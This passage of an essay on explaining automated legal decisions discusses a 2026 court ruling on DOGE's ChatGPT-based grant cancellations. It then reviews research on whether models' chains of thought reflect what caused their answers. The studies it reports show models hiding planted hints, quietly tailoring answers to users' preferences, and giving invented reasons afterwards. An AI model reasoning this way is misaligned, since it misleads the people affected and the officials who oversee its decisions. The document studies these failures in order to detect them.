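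Pasquale and Malgieri would still let agencies use scores to approve urgent claims quickly, without a written justification. They cite a study of 1,041,383 US disability insurance claims in which 36% succeeded at first and 59% in the end, so more than 200,000 people waited for benefits they were due. Someone who receives the benefit has little need for reasons they could contest, and giving no reasons is better than inventing them. This would not help the applicant in the benefit case, because a refusal calls for a true explanation.

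### Górski's case against technical explanations

Górski reaches a conclusion closer to Slosser and Olsen's, but argues from what ordinary people can use. The paper concerns a bank that rejects a loan application. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive entitles the customer to a clear and comprehensible explanation of a credit assessment that involves automated processing, including its logic and its effect on the decision.

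Existing methods could produce several kinds of statement about a rejected loan application. One might be that the customer's age, 55, contributed 40% towards the rejection. Another might be that the bank would have approved the loan for someone aged 50 or younger. A method designed to show applicants how to get approved might produce a suggestion to cancel some credit cards.

Górski objects that such methods help developers looking for faults but produce output that confuses everyone else. In earlier studies that Górski co-wrote, lawyers saw text in which software had highlighted the words that mattered most to its classification. The lawyers were unsure what to make of the highlights, since they were used to working with facts, evidence and chains of argument. Averages can also mislead, because income might carry half the weight across all of a bank's decisions while credit history determined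 a particular decision. And because many of these methods approximate the model with something simpler, they do not always describe it accurately.

Górski instead proposes "justifiable AI". The bank would give the customer a convincing account of the facts and the relevant law and contract terms, connected by a logical argument that a supervisory authority could also follow. Formulas, numerical weights or a bare statement that the bank had used AI would not meet this standard.

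The studies with lawyers are good evidence against sending customers raw technical output, but much weaker evidence that nobody needs it, because a regulator or an expert witness could use output that a customer could not. In Górski's own example, a customer who learns that age counted for 40% of the rejection can complain of age discrimination, as Górski recognises. A well-argued letter about income and debts would not reveal that age was a factor. The paper's title also makes a stronger claim than its conclusion, which is that the right to explanation covers both a technical explanation and a legal justification. That conclusion fits *Dun & Bradstreet* better than requiring justification alone would, since the Court of Justice required an account of the principles "actually applied".

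### When an official signs the draft

The usual reply to these objections is that a person signs the letter. Judges have long adopted drafts written by their clerks, and nobody asks what the clerk was thinking. On this view, an official who reads a model's draft, agrees with its grounds and signs it adopts those grounds. The agency then has someone who can answer for them, which also meets the complaint that nobody can question a model or hold it responsible.

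Whether a sound justification is enough depends on whether the official has reasons beyond the system's output before signing the decision. Górski compares a bank's use of a credit score with a court's use of an expert. Polish judges rarely depart from expert opinions, but a judge cannot justify a ruling merely by noting that an expert has settled the matter. Górski also cites the American litigation over COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. The courts tolerated its secrecy because the decision had a separate rationale. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, by contrast, officials relied on opaque risk scores and could give families no further reason.

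One test of whether an official has really adopted a draft's grounds is whether they would have changed the outcome if those grounds had turned out to be wrong. In the benefit case, if the official checks the physiotherapist's report and would have granted the claim had the report put the claimant's first rest within 50 metres, then the 50-metre rule is part of the actual cause of the refusal. This holds even if the model proposed refusal because of the missed appointment. If the official would have signed the refusal whatever the report said, the adoption is a formality.

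Even a careful check by an official does not always remove the model's influence. In a close case, the official might approve a well-argued refusal but would also have approved a well-argued grant. Whatever caused the model to draft a refusal then decided the case, even though the official agrees with every reason in the refusal letter.

Scholars disagree about when an authority may use reasons drafted by a model. Slosser and Olsen would allow it whenever the reasons are as good as a human's. Pasquale and Malgieri would forbid it for decisions reached by a score, and probably in general. Górski's comparison with experts suggests that an authority may rely on a system if the authority gives reasons beyond the system's verdict. Slosser and Olsen's standard is adequate for checking whether a decision is legally defensible, but too weak when someone alleges a hidden motive. A lawsuit over research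 grants shows how courts handle such allegations.

### The humanities grants

In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities had awarded to scholars, writers and institutions. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit created by presidential order to cut spending, ran the process. On 7 May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, declared the cancellations unlawful in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

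The endowment's staff had rated its grants for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related subjects. Justin Fox of DOGE wanted to find more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked "not applicable". He pasted short descriptions of the projects into ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and instructions to answer in under 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" followed by a brief explanation. Fox testified that he had not defined DEI for ChatGPT and did not know how it understood the term. Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

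ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. It also answered yes for a project to preserve recordings of Boston Pops concerts, stating that sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes diversity. Fox copied the answers into the spreadsheets that DOGE used to select grants. Of the cancelled grants, 1,057 were labeled DEI.

The endowment's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. He asked DOGE to spare projects whose listed rationale showed no DEI component, and Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE then drafted the cancellation letters and sent them with McDonald's typed signature. The letter quoted in the judgment did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. It said the endowment was redirecting its money to further the President's agenda. It also said the recipient's grant materially failed to comply with its terms, although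 nobody had made that finding about any particular recipient.

The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument", because DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. Fox described the answers as an intermediary step, but the government could not identify a case where he had disagreed with a rationale and kept the grant. McMahon held that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications in its official actions, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

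Adopting an answer can therefore mean acting on it or making it a considered reason, and the first does not imply the second. Acting on the answers was enough to make DOGE responsible, and the lack of any meaningful review was no defence.

### The grounds of the judgment

McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on three grounds. The cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech because DOGE had chosen grants to cancel based on their perceived viewpoint or association with the Biden administration. They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection because DOGE had used race, sex, religion and other protected characteristics as criteria. They were also *ultra vires*, or beyond DOGE's legal power, because Congress had given it no authority over the grants.

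The court did not decide the plaintiffs' claim that the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious under the Administrative Procedure Act, though reports of the case differ on this. Recent emergency orders from the Supreme Court had cast doubt on whether the court could hear the claim, and deciding it would not have given the plaintiffs any further relief. The summary on SDNY Blog correctly lists only the constitutional grounds and the lack of authority. The confusion may come from an earlier ruling in the same case that the plaintiffs were likely to succeed on this claim to the extent that it rested on the constitutional violation.

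The judgment is therefore not a precedent on whether an agency acts arbitrarily by relying on a language model, but it does bear on whether courts look behind stated reasons. The government first produced 27 documents as the complete record of its decision, and none showed how the grants were chosen. McMahon ordered it to supplement the record, explaining that a court cannot otherwise tell whether an agency's stated justifications reflect its real decision-making. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which, together with the testimony, revealed the prompt, the spreadsheets and the use of ChatGPT.

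### Whether interpretability would have changed the result

The ruling on authority depended on who made the decisions, so no finding about ChatGPT's internal workings would have changed it. Emails and testimony established who made them. In one email, McDonald told Fox that "it's your decision".

The First Amendment ruling did not depend on the model's workings either. The prompt contained the unlawful criterion, and McMahon held that it did not matter whether the DEI label was correct for a given project. DOGE cancelled a grant for Boston Pops recordings because of the label, so even a perfect explanation of why ChatGPT linked the recordings to diversity would have been irrelevant. The grants cancelled only because they dated from the Biden years raised no question about the model.

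Interpretability had the most to offer on equal protection. McMahon read the rationales as showing that, in hundreds of instances, ChatGPT had labelled a grant solely because the grant involved a particular race, gender or other protected trait. She compared two projects about veterans. ChatGPT answered yes for one on Chinese American veterans and no for one involving veterans in West Texas. She inferred the actual cause of an output partly from the model's own account of it, and the two descriptions also differed in other ways. A researcher could have tested the inference by changing only the ethnic group in a description and running the prompt many times.

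McMahon also suggested that ChatGPT may have inferred what DOGE wanted and supplied rationales to match. An experiment confirming this would have weakened the claim that race alone produced the answers. The government would still have lost, because Fox had separately searched every description for words such as "tribal", "immigrant" and "gay", and had testified that he agreed with ChatGPT about a documentary on an 1873 massacre of Black Americans because the documentary was "focused on a singular race".

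This testimony shows the value of being able to question a person. Under oath, Fox had to explain his criteria, and lawyers could compare his answers with his spreadsheets. Cavanaugh admitted that the "pressure from the top" Fox had described to McDonald did not come from the White House and was a tactic to speed things up. Questioning ChatGPT a year later would only have produced new text.

The case was unusually easy to prove because the prompt named the disfavoured subject and an official endorsed the discriminatory reasons. Suppose Fox had instead asked whether each project was good value for money, kept only the yes-or-no answers and testified that he had never thought about race. If the model had then disfavoured projects on Black history, neither the prompt nor the testimony would have explained why. The plaintiffs could have shown a pattern in the results, but they would have needed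 evidence about what caused the model's answers to show that the pattern was due to race rather than length, cost or subject.

It is uncertain whether such evidence would have won the case. McMahon explains that the government violates equal protection if it classifies people expressly by race, applies a neutral policy in an intentionally discriminatory way, or has a discriminatory purpose behind a policy with unequal effects. Her reasoning on adoption suggests that a classification hidden inside the model could count as the government's own. But she did not have to decide whether it would, because the protected characteristic appeared openly in the rationales that DOGE adopted. If well-meaning officials at a benefits agency used a neutral prompt, their case would resemble the harder one, where the classification is hidden, more than the DOGE case.

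### Which challenges depend on the actual cause

Courts can decide many legal challenges, such as those over a wrong threshold or missing reasons, without knowing the actual cause of the decision. If a letter omits the physiotherapist's report, proof that the model took the report into account would not normally make the letter's reasons adequate. If the complaint is that the wrong person decided, the court needs to know who controlled the outcome, and emails or access logs will usually show this better than any study of the model.

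A challenge depends on the actual cause if it alleges that the authority acted for an improper purpose, gave a false reason, relied on a forbidden factor or intentionally discriminated. So does a GDPR claim that a company misdescribed the principles it applied. Even a flawless justification does not defeat these claims. In the grants case, the relevant cause was human choices, which ordinary documents revealed. Interpretability becomes important when the model's output effectively decided the outcome and neither the prompt nor the people involved can explain that output.

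Some discrimination claims fall between these groups. EU law also prohibits indirect discrimination, where a neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. A claimant can establish the disadvantage from the pattern of decisions, without examining how the model works or proving intent. If the benefits agency refused disabled women far more often than disabled men with similar evidence, the agency would have to justify the disparity even if every letter cited the 50-metre rule correctly.

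## Whether a model's stated reasons are the ones that produced its answer

When a complaint depends on what caused a decision, the easiest evidence to obtain is the text the model wrote, both the grounds in its letter and any chain of thought before them. In the benefit case, the chain of thought might compare the walk to the shop with the physiotherapist's report without mentioning the missed appointment. The applicant would want to know whether this omission means the note about the appointment had no effect on the decision. Researchers have tested many models for such omissions, first on exam questions and more recently on legal ones.

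### Correct, plausible and faithful

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the output. A faithful explanation can still be legally wrong or implausible, meaning unconvincing to a reader. For example, the chain of thought "she missed her assessment, so refuse" would be faithful if the note about the missed assessment caused the refusal, but no tribunal would accept that reason as a ground for refusing.

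Nobody can observe every influence on an output, so researchers define faithfulness by how the output would change under different conditions. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be self-consistent, changes the factors that a chain of thought presents as decisive and checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, start instead from factors that should have no effect. Their work is about models that grade summaries, but their condition applies to any decision:

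Pr(*r* | *X*, *C*) = Pr(*r* | *X*)

Here *r* is the decision, *X* is the evidence and *C* is a cue that is not evidence, such as the note about the appointment. The equation holds if adding or removing the cue leaves the probability of each decision unchanged. Tapwal and colleagues call this cue invariance and require the explanation to be stable in the same way.

A model can violate cue invariance and still explain its answer faithfully, for example by refusing an application because of the missed appointment and saying so. A public authority needs both cue invariance and faithfulness, because the note should not affect the decision and the applicant needs to find out if it did.

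### Planting a hint

The most common experiment adds a hint to a question and checks whether the model's reasoning acknowledges it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before answering. All 12 were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor believed the answer was B. If the answer changed to the hinted option, Young counted the hint as an influence. A second model then read the chain of thought and judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint.

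Young also recounts how the method developed. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that biasing features in a prompt could change a model's answer without being mentioned in its chain of thought. That year, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly by task. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

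The newer models in Young's experiment did better on average, acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 influenced answers. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The type of hint mattered more than model size, which explained almost none of this variation. In their reasoning, the models acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases but a professor's opinion in only 53.9%. In a benefit office, the nearest equivalent to the professor's opinion would be a colleague's remark in the file that the claim looks weak.

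These percentages depend heavily on how researchers count. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its 2025 score, which Young attributes partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A second method, which searched for keywords and then asked a panel of models about the unclear cases, gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%, and a rate of 97.3% instead of 53.9% for the professor hint. Much of that gap probably arises because a chain of thought can mention a fact without showing that the answer depended on it. For example, a keyword search would count a chain of thought that lists the missed appointment among the facts of the case, even if it never shows that the missed appointment led to the refusal.

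### Cues inside a file

The missed appointment would reach the model in a document, whereas Young's hints were part of the question. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested this difference on 15 open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion weights. Each model received a task, such as advising on a county vote about resettling refugees, along with signs of the user's political or ethical leanings. These appeared either in the user's message or in material fetched by a software tool, such as emails or notes. Some were explicit statements of the preference, and others only implied it.

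When an answer followed the preference, Gema and colleagues checked whether the chain of thought included a decision to tailor the answer. In all 15 models, such decisions appeared less often when the cue came from the fetched material, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. They also appeared less often when the model had to infer the preference. Each preference had only two sides, so some answers may have matched it by coincidence, with no decision to tailor them. This could explain part of the gap, but the pattern is still a bad sign for decisions based on case files, where most cues are indirect and come from documents.

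An agency might try to solve the problem by instructing the model to attribute every relevant point to its source. When Gema and colleagues tested such an instruction, the gap between the two routes narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven models where it narrowed, this was mainly because the models more often tailored their answers to cues in the user's message without saying so, which made their reasoning less informative.

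Another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, also read the transcripts and scored how far each answer had been tailored. It scored a randomly chosen tailored answer higher than an untailored one a little over 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the cue came from fetched material, reading the chain of thought as well as the answer did not detectably improve its scores.

Planting a cue tests one suspected influence at a time. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points to unfaithful reasoning without any planted cue, as when a model answers yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" and gives an argument for each. A model could therefore acknowledge every planted cue and still omit an influence that nobody tested.

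### Swapping the legal authority

The reasons in a legal decision are distinctive because they name a rule. Sadhu and colleagues tested whether the verdict depends on the rule named. They kept the facts of each case fixed and replaced the legal authority the model had to apply. They used seven open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion weights and usually 30 cases per condition. "Authority" meant something different in each of the four datasets, as the table shows.

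| Dataset | What the researchers replaced | Verdicts that changed | Verdicts that changed where the correct answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECHR (European Court of Human Rights cases) | The article of the Convention, such as Article 8 on private life with Article 3 on torture | 31.0–65.5% | 21.4–53.3% |
| SCOTUS (US Supreme Court opinions) | The subject area, such as criminal procedure with economic activity | 30.0–76.7% | 33.3–66.7% |
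| ContractNLI (confidentiality agreements) | The contractual obligation | 43.3–50.0% | 50.0–66.7% |
| CaseHOLD (US case law) | The name of the cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe" | 0.0–21.7% | Does not apply |

The models named the right authority in 66.7% to 100% of their outputs. However, the prompt told them to name the authority, and they usually did so by restating the question in their opening sentence. Since the name appears almost every time, readers can infer very little from its presence about whether the verdict depended on it.

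It is harder to say how often the verdicts should have changed, because two authorities can properly lead to the same result. If a prisoner's treatment violated neither Article 8 nor Article 3, a model that applies both articles perfectly will answer "no violation" twice. In ContractNLI the correct answers differed for only 12 of the 30 documents, so a perfect model would have changed its verdict 40% of the time, slightly less often than the real models did. Qwen3-8B changed 13 verdicts, eight among the 12 documents where a change was right and five among the 18 where it was wrong.

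CaseHOLD has the lowest figures but is the weakest evidence of unfaithful reasoning. The task is to pick the holding that a passage from a judgment attributes to an earlier case. Replacing the case's name with "Doe v. Roe" leaves the rest of the passage intact, so a careful lawyer would still pick the same holding. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that the name may be redundant. SCOTUS has a different weakness, because a subject area is a label for an opinion, not a rule that a court applies.

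The last column of the table is the fairest test, because a model that applied each authority correctly would change its verdict every time, and no model came close to that. But a model can rely on an authority and still misapply it, so ordinary mistakes also lower these figures. Suppose a model gets each of the two questions right 77% of the time and its errors are independent. Its verdicts will differ when it is right both times or wrong both times, which happens about 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²). Three of the models were about 77% accurate on ContractNLI, and each changed 66.7% of its verdicts, so mistakes alone could explain why these three fell short of 100%.

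They don't seem to explain it on the European cases. Qwen3-8B was right about the original article 89% of the time. By the same calculation, it should have changed its answer in about 80% of cases, but it did so in only 48%. The calculation assumes that the model is equally accurate on the substitute article, which may not be true. Even so, the result fits Sadhu and colleagues' hypothesis that models first name the authority as a formality and then decide largely on the pattern of the facts. Such a model might find a violation whenever the facts look bad, whichever article the question mentions.

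To see how much of the change in verdicts came from wording, Sadhu and colleagues rephrased the question while keeping its meaning, the article and the facts the same. In the five models they tested on the European cases, rephrasing changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts, while swapping the article changed 31.0% to 58.6%. The article therefore had some effect beyond the change in wording. It is also worrying that rephrasing alone changed roughly one verdict in six.

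The researchers also substituted an invented authority with no legal standing, but the results are harder to interpret. This substitution changed 10.0% to 51.7% of verdicts on the European cases, and for both Qwen models it had more effect than a real article did. They treat this as a measure of general instability. But nobody can violate a provision that doesn't exist, so a change from "violation" to "no violation" would be the right response in about half of the sample.

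The experiment does not show that the models ignored the authorities, although the title *Cited but Not Consulted* suggests they did. Sadhu and colleagues say they use "consulted" only as shorthand. The samples are also small. The lowest result from the main pair of European articles, 31.0%, has a 95% confidence interval of 13.8% to 48.3%.

*JPO* (2026), a paper on predicting criminal judgments, avoids the problem that two authorities can lead to the same result. Lawyers edited one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the quantity of drugs, and the researchers checked whether the model's predicted article, charge or sentence changed in the direction it should under the law. Because every edit should change the outcome, an unchanged prediction is always a failure. However, the model could have failed either because it made a legal mistake or because it based its answer on something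 other than the edited fact.

### Reasons that stay the same when the causes change

*Judge AI*, by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, compared the factors that affected a model's rulings with those its rationales mentioned. GPT-4o decided the same war crimes appeal 100 times, 25 times for each combination of precedent and defendant (sympathetic or unsympathetic). In the main experiment, 99% of the rationales mentioned precedent, the only factor that affected the rulings, so the model's stated reasons roughly matched its behaviour.

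When Posner and Saran changed their instructions and told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account, precedent no longer had a clear effect on its rulings, yet 89% of the rationales still cited it. A court can cite a precedent to explain why it doesn't apply, so the citations were not necessarily false, but a reader counting them would have overestimated how much precedent mattered.

In another version, GPT-4o played a legal scholar assessing whether the trial court had been right. This time the defendant's character affected the results, but none of the rationales mentioned it. The article reports that GPT-4o agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic, whereas the judges tended to do the opposite. The unmentioned influence was therefore not simply a copy of a human bias that a reviewer would know to look for.

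Posner and Saran also asked GPT-4o to rule in the style of five legal philosophies, using the version of the case with a sympathetic defendant and a precedent for upholding the conviction. It upheld the conviction every time, even when the instruction changed its argument. Under legal realism, which gives weight to the practical consequences of a ruling, it argued from the realities of modern warfare.

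All of this evidence comes from one appeal and mainly from one older model. When Posner and Saran reran the original experiment on newer models, they found no effect of sympathy in Gemini 3 Pro, an effect in Llama 4 Scout, and an effect in GPT-4.1 at only one of two temperature settings. Finding out whether a particular model is prone to a hidden influence therefore requires testing that model with the settings and instructions the agency uses.

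### Reasoning that the reader never sees

The letter that the applicant receives may omit influences that appear in the model's chain of thought. Young compared chains of thought with final answers by counting keywords. Across the 12 models, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned an influential hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young calls this suppression, but the questions were multiple choice, and the task didn't require the final answers to list their influences. The consequence for an applicant is the same either way, because the agency is least likely to send her the chain of thought, which is the most informative text.

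With many commercial models, the agency doesn't have that text either. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, asked GPT-5.4 to assess recent freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Depending on the prompt, OpenAI billed them for an average of 1,709 to 3,550 tokens of internal reasoning per case, more than the 963 to 1,341 tokens in the visible assessment. OpenAI never releases this reasoning in full, though it may return a short summary. With the simplest prompt, that summary was empty half the time.

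An outsider can still change the file and see whether GPT-5.4's answer changes, but cannot check whether the factor responsible appears in the hidden reasoning. Most of the evidence about chains of thought comes from open-weight models for this reason, and an agency that uses a closed model cannot assume that the results apply to that model.

Raina and colleagues evaluated the quality of the visible assessments. With the simplest prompt, GPT-5.4 covered the four steps of the Court's legal test in more than nine in ten cases, but its analysis was often shallow. In a case about printouts sent to a prisoner in Turkey, it wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" finding the restriction unlawful. A firm finding that the restriction was unlawful would have settled the case under the Court's test, but GPT-5.4 went on to the next step as if the question were still open.

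GPT-5.4 predicted the Court's ruling correctly in 77% to 82% of cases, while always answering "violation" would have scored 77%. The law students who graded its assessments gave them almost the same average score for thoroughness when the prediction was right (4.27 out of 5) as when it was wrong (4.20). Because the scores were clustered near the top of the scale, a correlation would have been hard to detect. Still, a reader could not have used the assessments' thoroughness to tell which predictions were right, let alone what had produced them.

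An agency with thousands of letters might want another model to check the reasons. Raina and colleagues had three leading models grade the same assessments as the students. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with one another on thoroughness was 0.41, against 0.09 for the students. The students' figure is misleadingly low because nearly all their scores were high, and they were within one point of each other 87% of the time. However, each model's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33), so the models seem to share a standard that differs from the students'. The models were also judging quality, so they would give a false reason a high score if it was well made.

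### Asking the model afterwards

If the letter is unclear, an official might ask the model the applicant's question. To test how far such answers can be trusted, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, planted the cause of a model's output themselves. They asked three open-weight models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a sentence into the chain of thought as though the model had written it. One version said to avoid Einstein because political propaganda had used his name. Another gave a deliberately extreme reason, a hatred of humans.

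The insertions reduced the share of lists that included the expected name from over 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the reason. When Hao and colleagues then asked why the name was missing, the models gave the planted reason in 14.2% to 70.9% of replies when it was plausible, and in 1.0% to 17.9% when it was extreme. In the other replies, they often gave an unrelated explanation, such as a wish to represent a range of scientific fields.

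In this experiment, unlike most others, the researchers knew for certain what had caused the model's answer. The result is a strong reason not to accept a model's later account of its decision as evidence of what happened, even though listing scientists has little in common with benefit law and no agency would insert sentences into its model's reasoning. The models were also least likely to give the reason when it was disreputable, which is when an applicant would most need to hear it.

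### When the text does the work

The same experiment provides evidence in favour of stated reasons. Changing the chain of thought changed the answer, so the text was part of what produced the output. This is expected because a model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of a calculation it can complete before it produces the next token. For longer calculations, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. If it must work out 14 months of arrears at three different benefit rates, the written subtotals are likely to be the ones it uses.

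*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews studies that found a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. For easier questions, the paper cites evidence of "performative" reasoning, where the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a related result that a model's activations before it wrote any reasoning predicted whether it would use a hint, and did so as well as a monitor that read the whole chain of thought.

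In a five-day student project using 92 invented criminal cases, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz interrupted a small DeepSeek model after each sentence of its reasoning and measured whether it leaned towards guilty or innocent. In a drugs case, it swung sharply towards guilty after a sentence about the large quantity and the dealing equipment, then back to neutral after one about the defendant's innocent explanation for the scales and bags. In some cases the leaning reversed near the end of the reasoning. With a larger Llama model, replacing one sentence and letting the model continue could flip the verdict. The sentences that mattered most usually recalled facts from the case.

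The project was small and its cases were machine-written, but it shows what a chain of thought looks like when it affects the answer. The written reasoning may matter in legal tasks such as weighing contested evidence. It is less likely to matter in a refusal under the 50-metre rule, because the model can compare a distance with a threshold in a single step, without writing anything down.

A stated reason can also affect the answer and still be an incomplete explanation. Suppose the note about the missed appointment makes the model more likely to write a sentence stressing the walk to the shop, and that sentence then changes the result to a refusal. The stated reason is a cause, because deleting the sentence would change the outcome. But the applicant would still not learn why the model stressed the walk instead of the physiotherapist's report.

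Developers are trying to train models to reason more faithfully, for example by rewarding chains of thought that let a reader predict the model's behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that each method improves one proxy for faithfulness, and that the gains may not carry over to other tests. A vendor's claim that its model reasons faithfully therefore means little unless the vendor names the test and gives some evidence that it resembles the agency's work.

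### What follows for a written judgment

The reasons in a model's draft may satisfy a court that reviews only the letter, but they are weak evidence of why the model favoured that outcome. A correct citation barely strengthens that evidence, because these models produce citations whether or not the outcome depends on them.

The omission of an improper factor is slightly stronger evidence, depending on whether it is missing from the chain of thought or only from the letter. Suppose a tribunal starts with a 50% probability that the missed appointment influenced the model. If models acknowledge such influences in their chains of thought 69.7% of the time, as in Young's experiment, and never report one that didn't exist, a chain of thought that doesn't mention the appointment lowers the probability to about 23%. If the tribunal has only the letter, and letters mention influences 28.6% of the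 time, the probability falls only to about 42%. The rates for benefit files are unknown and could be lower, since models seldom acknowledged cues in fetched documents.

An agency should therefore have the model reason before it states an outcome, and keep the full chain of thought with the file. If someone may later allege that a decision had a hidden ground, this is a reason not to use a closed model unless the vendor agrees to preserve the reasoning and show it to a court. If the preserved text refers to the note about the missed appointment as a reason to refuse, the applicant can cite that passage to the agency. If it doesn't, someone will have to test the note's influence by removing it from the file and rerunning the model many times.

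## Which facts moved the output and what would have changed it

Input attribution scores the parts of an input by how much they moved the output. The simplest way to do this is to remove one part, here the note about the missed appointment, and rerun the model. An agency can do this even with a closed model, because the method needs only the file and the model's answers. It does not rely on the model's own explanation of its reasons.

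### Scoring each part of a file

The tester divides the file into parts, such as documents, sentences or tokens, and picks a number to represent the output, such as the share of runs that end in refusal. The tester then removes one part, runs the model again and records how far the number falls. If the model refuses the claim in 90% of runs with the whole file and in 60% without the note, the note's score is 30 percentage points. With 100 runs of each version, the margin of error is about 11 points either way. With 10 runs of each, it is about 36 points, so a quick test could miss the effect.

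The score also depends on how the note is removed. Deleting it also shortens the file. Overwriting it with blank filler produces a text unlike those in the training data, which may itself change the score. Replacing it with a sentence saying that the applicant attended her appointment also tests the effect of attendance, which might count in her favour.

Someone with access to the weights can avoid most of the reruns by using gradients. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, and a gradient is the rate at which the score for "refuse" changes as one of those numbers changes. One pass backwards through the network computes these rates for every token. But gradients describe the effect of tiny changes, so they may not predict the effect of removing a whole sentence. A variant called integrated gradients therefore averages the rates along a path from a blank input to the real one.

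LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) deletes random combinations of parts of a file and records the model's output for each altered copy. It then fits a simple sum that approximates the model's behaviour on files close to the original. The sum has one coefficient for each part, which is that part's score. Because the deletions are random, two runs of LIME on the same file can produce different scores.

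### A Shapley value worked out

Removing one part at a time doesn't reveal a part's influence when another part has the same effect. Suppose a doctor's letter in the file also mentions the 200-metre walk, and either statement is enough to produce refusals in 90% of runs, compared with 10% when neither is present. Removing one statement leaves the rate at 90%, so each scores zero, although removing both lowers the rate by 80 percentage points.

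Shapley values solve this problem with a game theory rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. The tester adds the parts to an empty file in every possible order and averages each part's contribution. Whichever statement comes first adds 80 points and the other adds nothing, so each scores 40.

The same calculation works for the applicant's statement about the shop and the note about the appointment. Suppose the refusal rates are as follows.

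| Parts in the file | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| Shop statement only | 60% |
| Appointment note only | 30% |
| Both | 90% |

If the shop statement goes in first, it adds 40 points and the note then adds 30. If the note goes in first, it adds 10 points and the shop statement then adds 60. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders, which is (40 + 60) / 2 = 50 points for the shop statement and (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 points for the note. The two values add up to the 70-point rise from 20% to 90%.

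SHAP, a widely used method based on this rule, splits a model's prediction in the same way:

prediction for this person = average prediction + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d

Here each φ is the score of one of the *d* facts about the person. The sum is exact, but a single score may not show what removing that fact would do. The note scores 20 points, yet removing it from the full file lowers the refusal rate by 30 points, because the note raises the rate more when the shop statement is also there. The number of combinations doubles with each added part, so a file of 20 sentences has more than a million, and each one would need many runs. In practice the software estimates the scores from a sample of combinations.

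### When the output is a letter

These methods need a number to divide up. A credit score or a yes-or-no prediction provides one, but a letter does not, so the tester has to choose a number to represent it, and each choice leaves something out.

One option is to measure the probability the model assigns to a particular text. *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the odds of each token given the tokens before it, and adds up their logarithms. This works well for a short verdict such as "Assault". It is less useful for a whole letter, because a refusal can be worded in countless ways. Removing the note might make one wording less likely while the model still refuses using another.

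Once the model has written "refuse", much of the rest of the letter depends on that word, so a test of a later sentence will attribute it to the letter's earlier text instead of the file. Similarly, if the tester removes the note but keeps the old chain of thought, the test will miss any influence the note had on that reasoning. The model therefore has to rewrite both the reasoning and the letter for each altered file. For the applicant's purposes, the tester can then count the refusals and grants among the complete letters, but this reduces the output to a yes or no again and doesn't explain why the letter says what it says.

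Chen and colleagues used their score to check whether correct verdicts rested on bad grounds. In one criminal case, Andy chased Charlie with an axe and bit him, causing a slight injury, and Bob then killed Charlie with a shovel. They masked every combination of ten phrases (1,024 in all) and measured the model's score for the verdict "Assault" against Andy each time. From these scores they calculated interactions, which are effects that phrases have only in combination. In the benefit example, the interaction between the shop statement and the note is 90 − 60 − 30 + 20 = 20 points.

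Sixteen legal experts and volunteers had sorted the phrases in each case. "With an axe" was relevant to Andy's guilt, "morning" was irrelevant, and "with a shovel" was forbidden because it described Bob. Chen and colleagues report that over half of the interactions they found were unreasonable or wrong as grounds for the verdict, even when the verdict was right.

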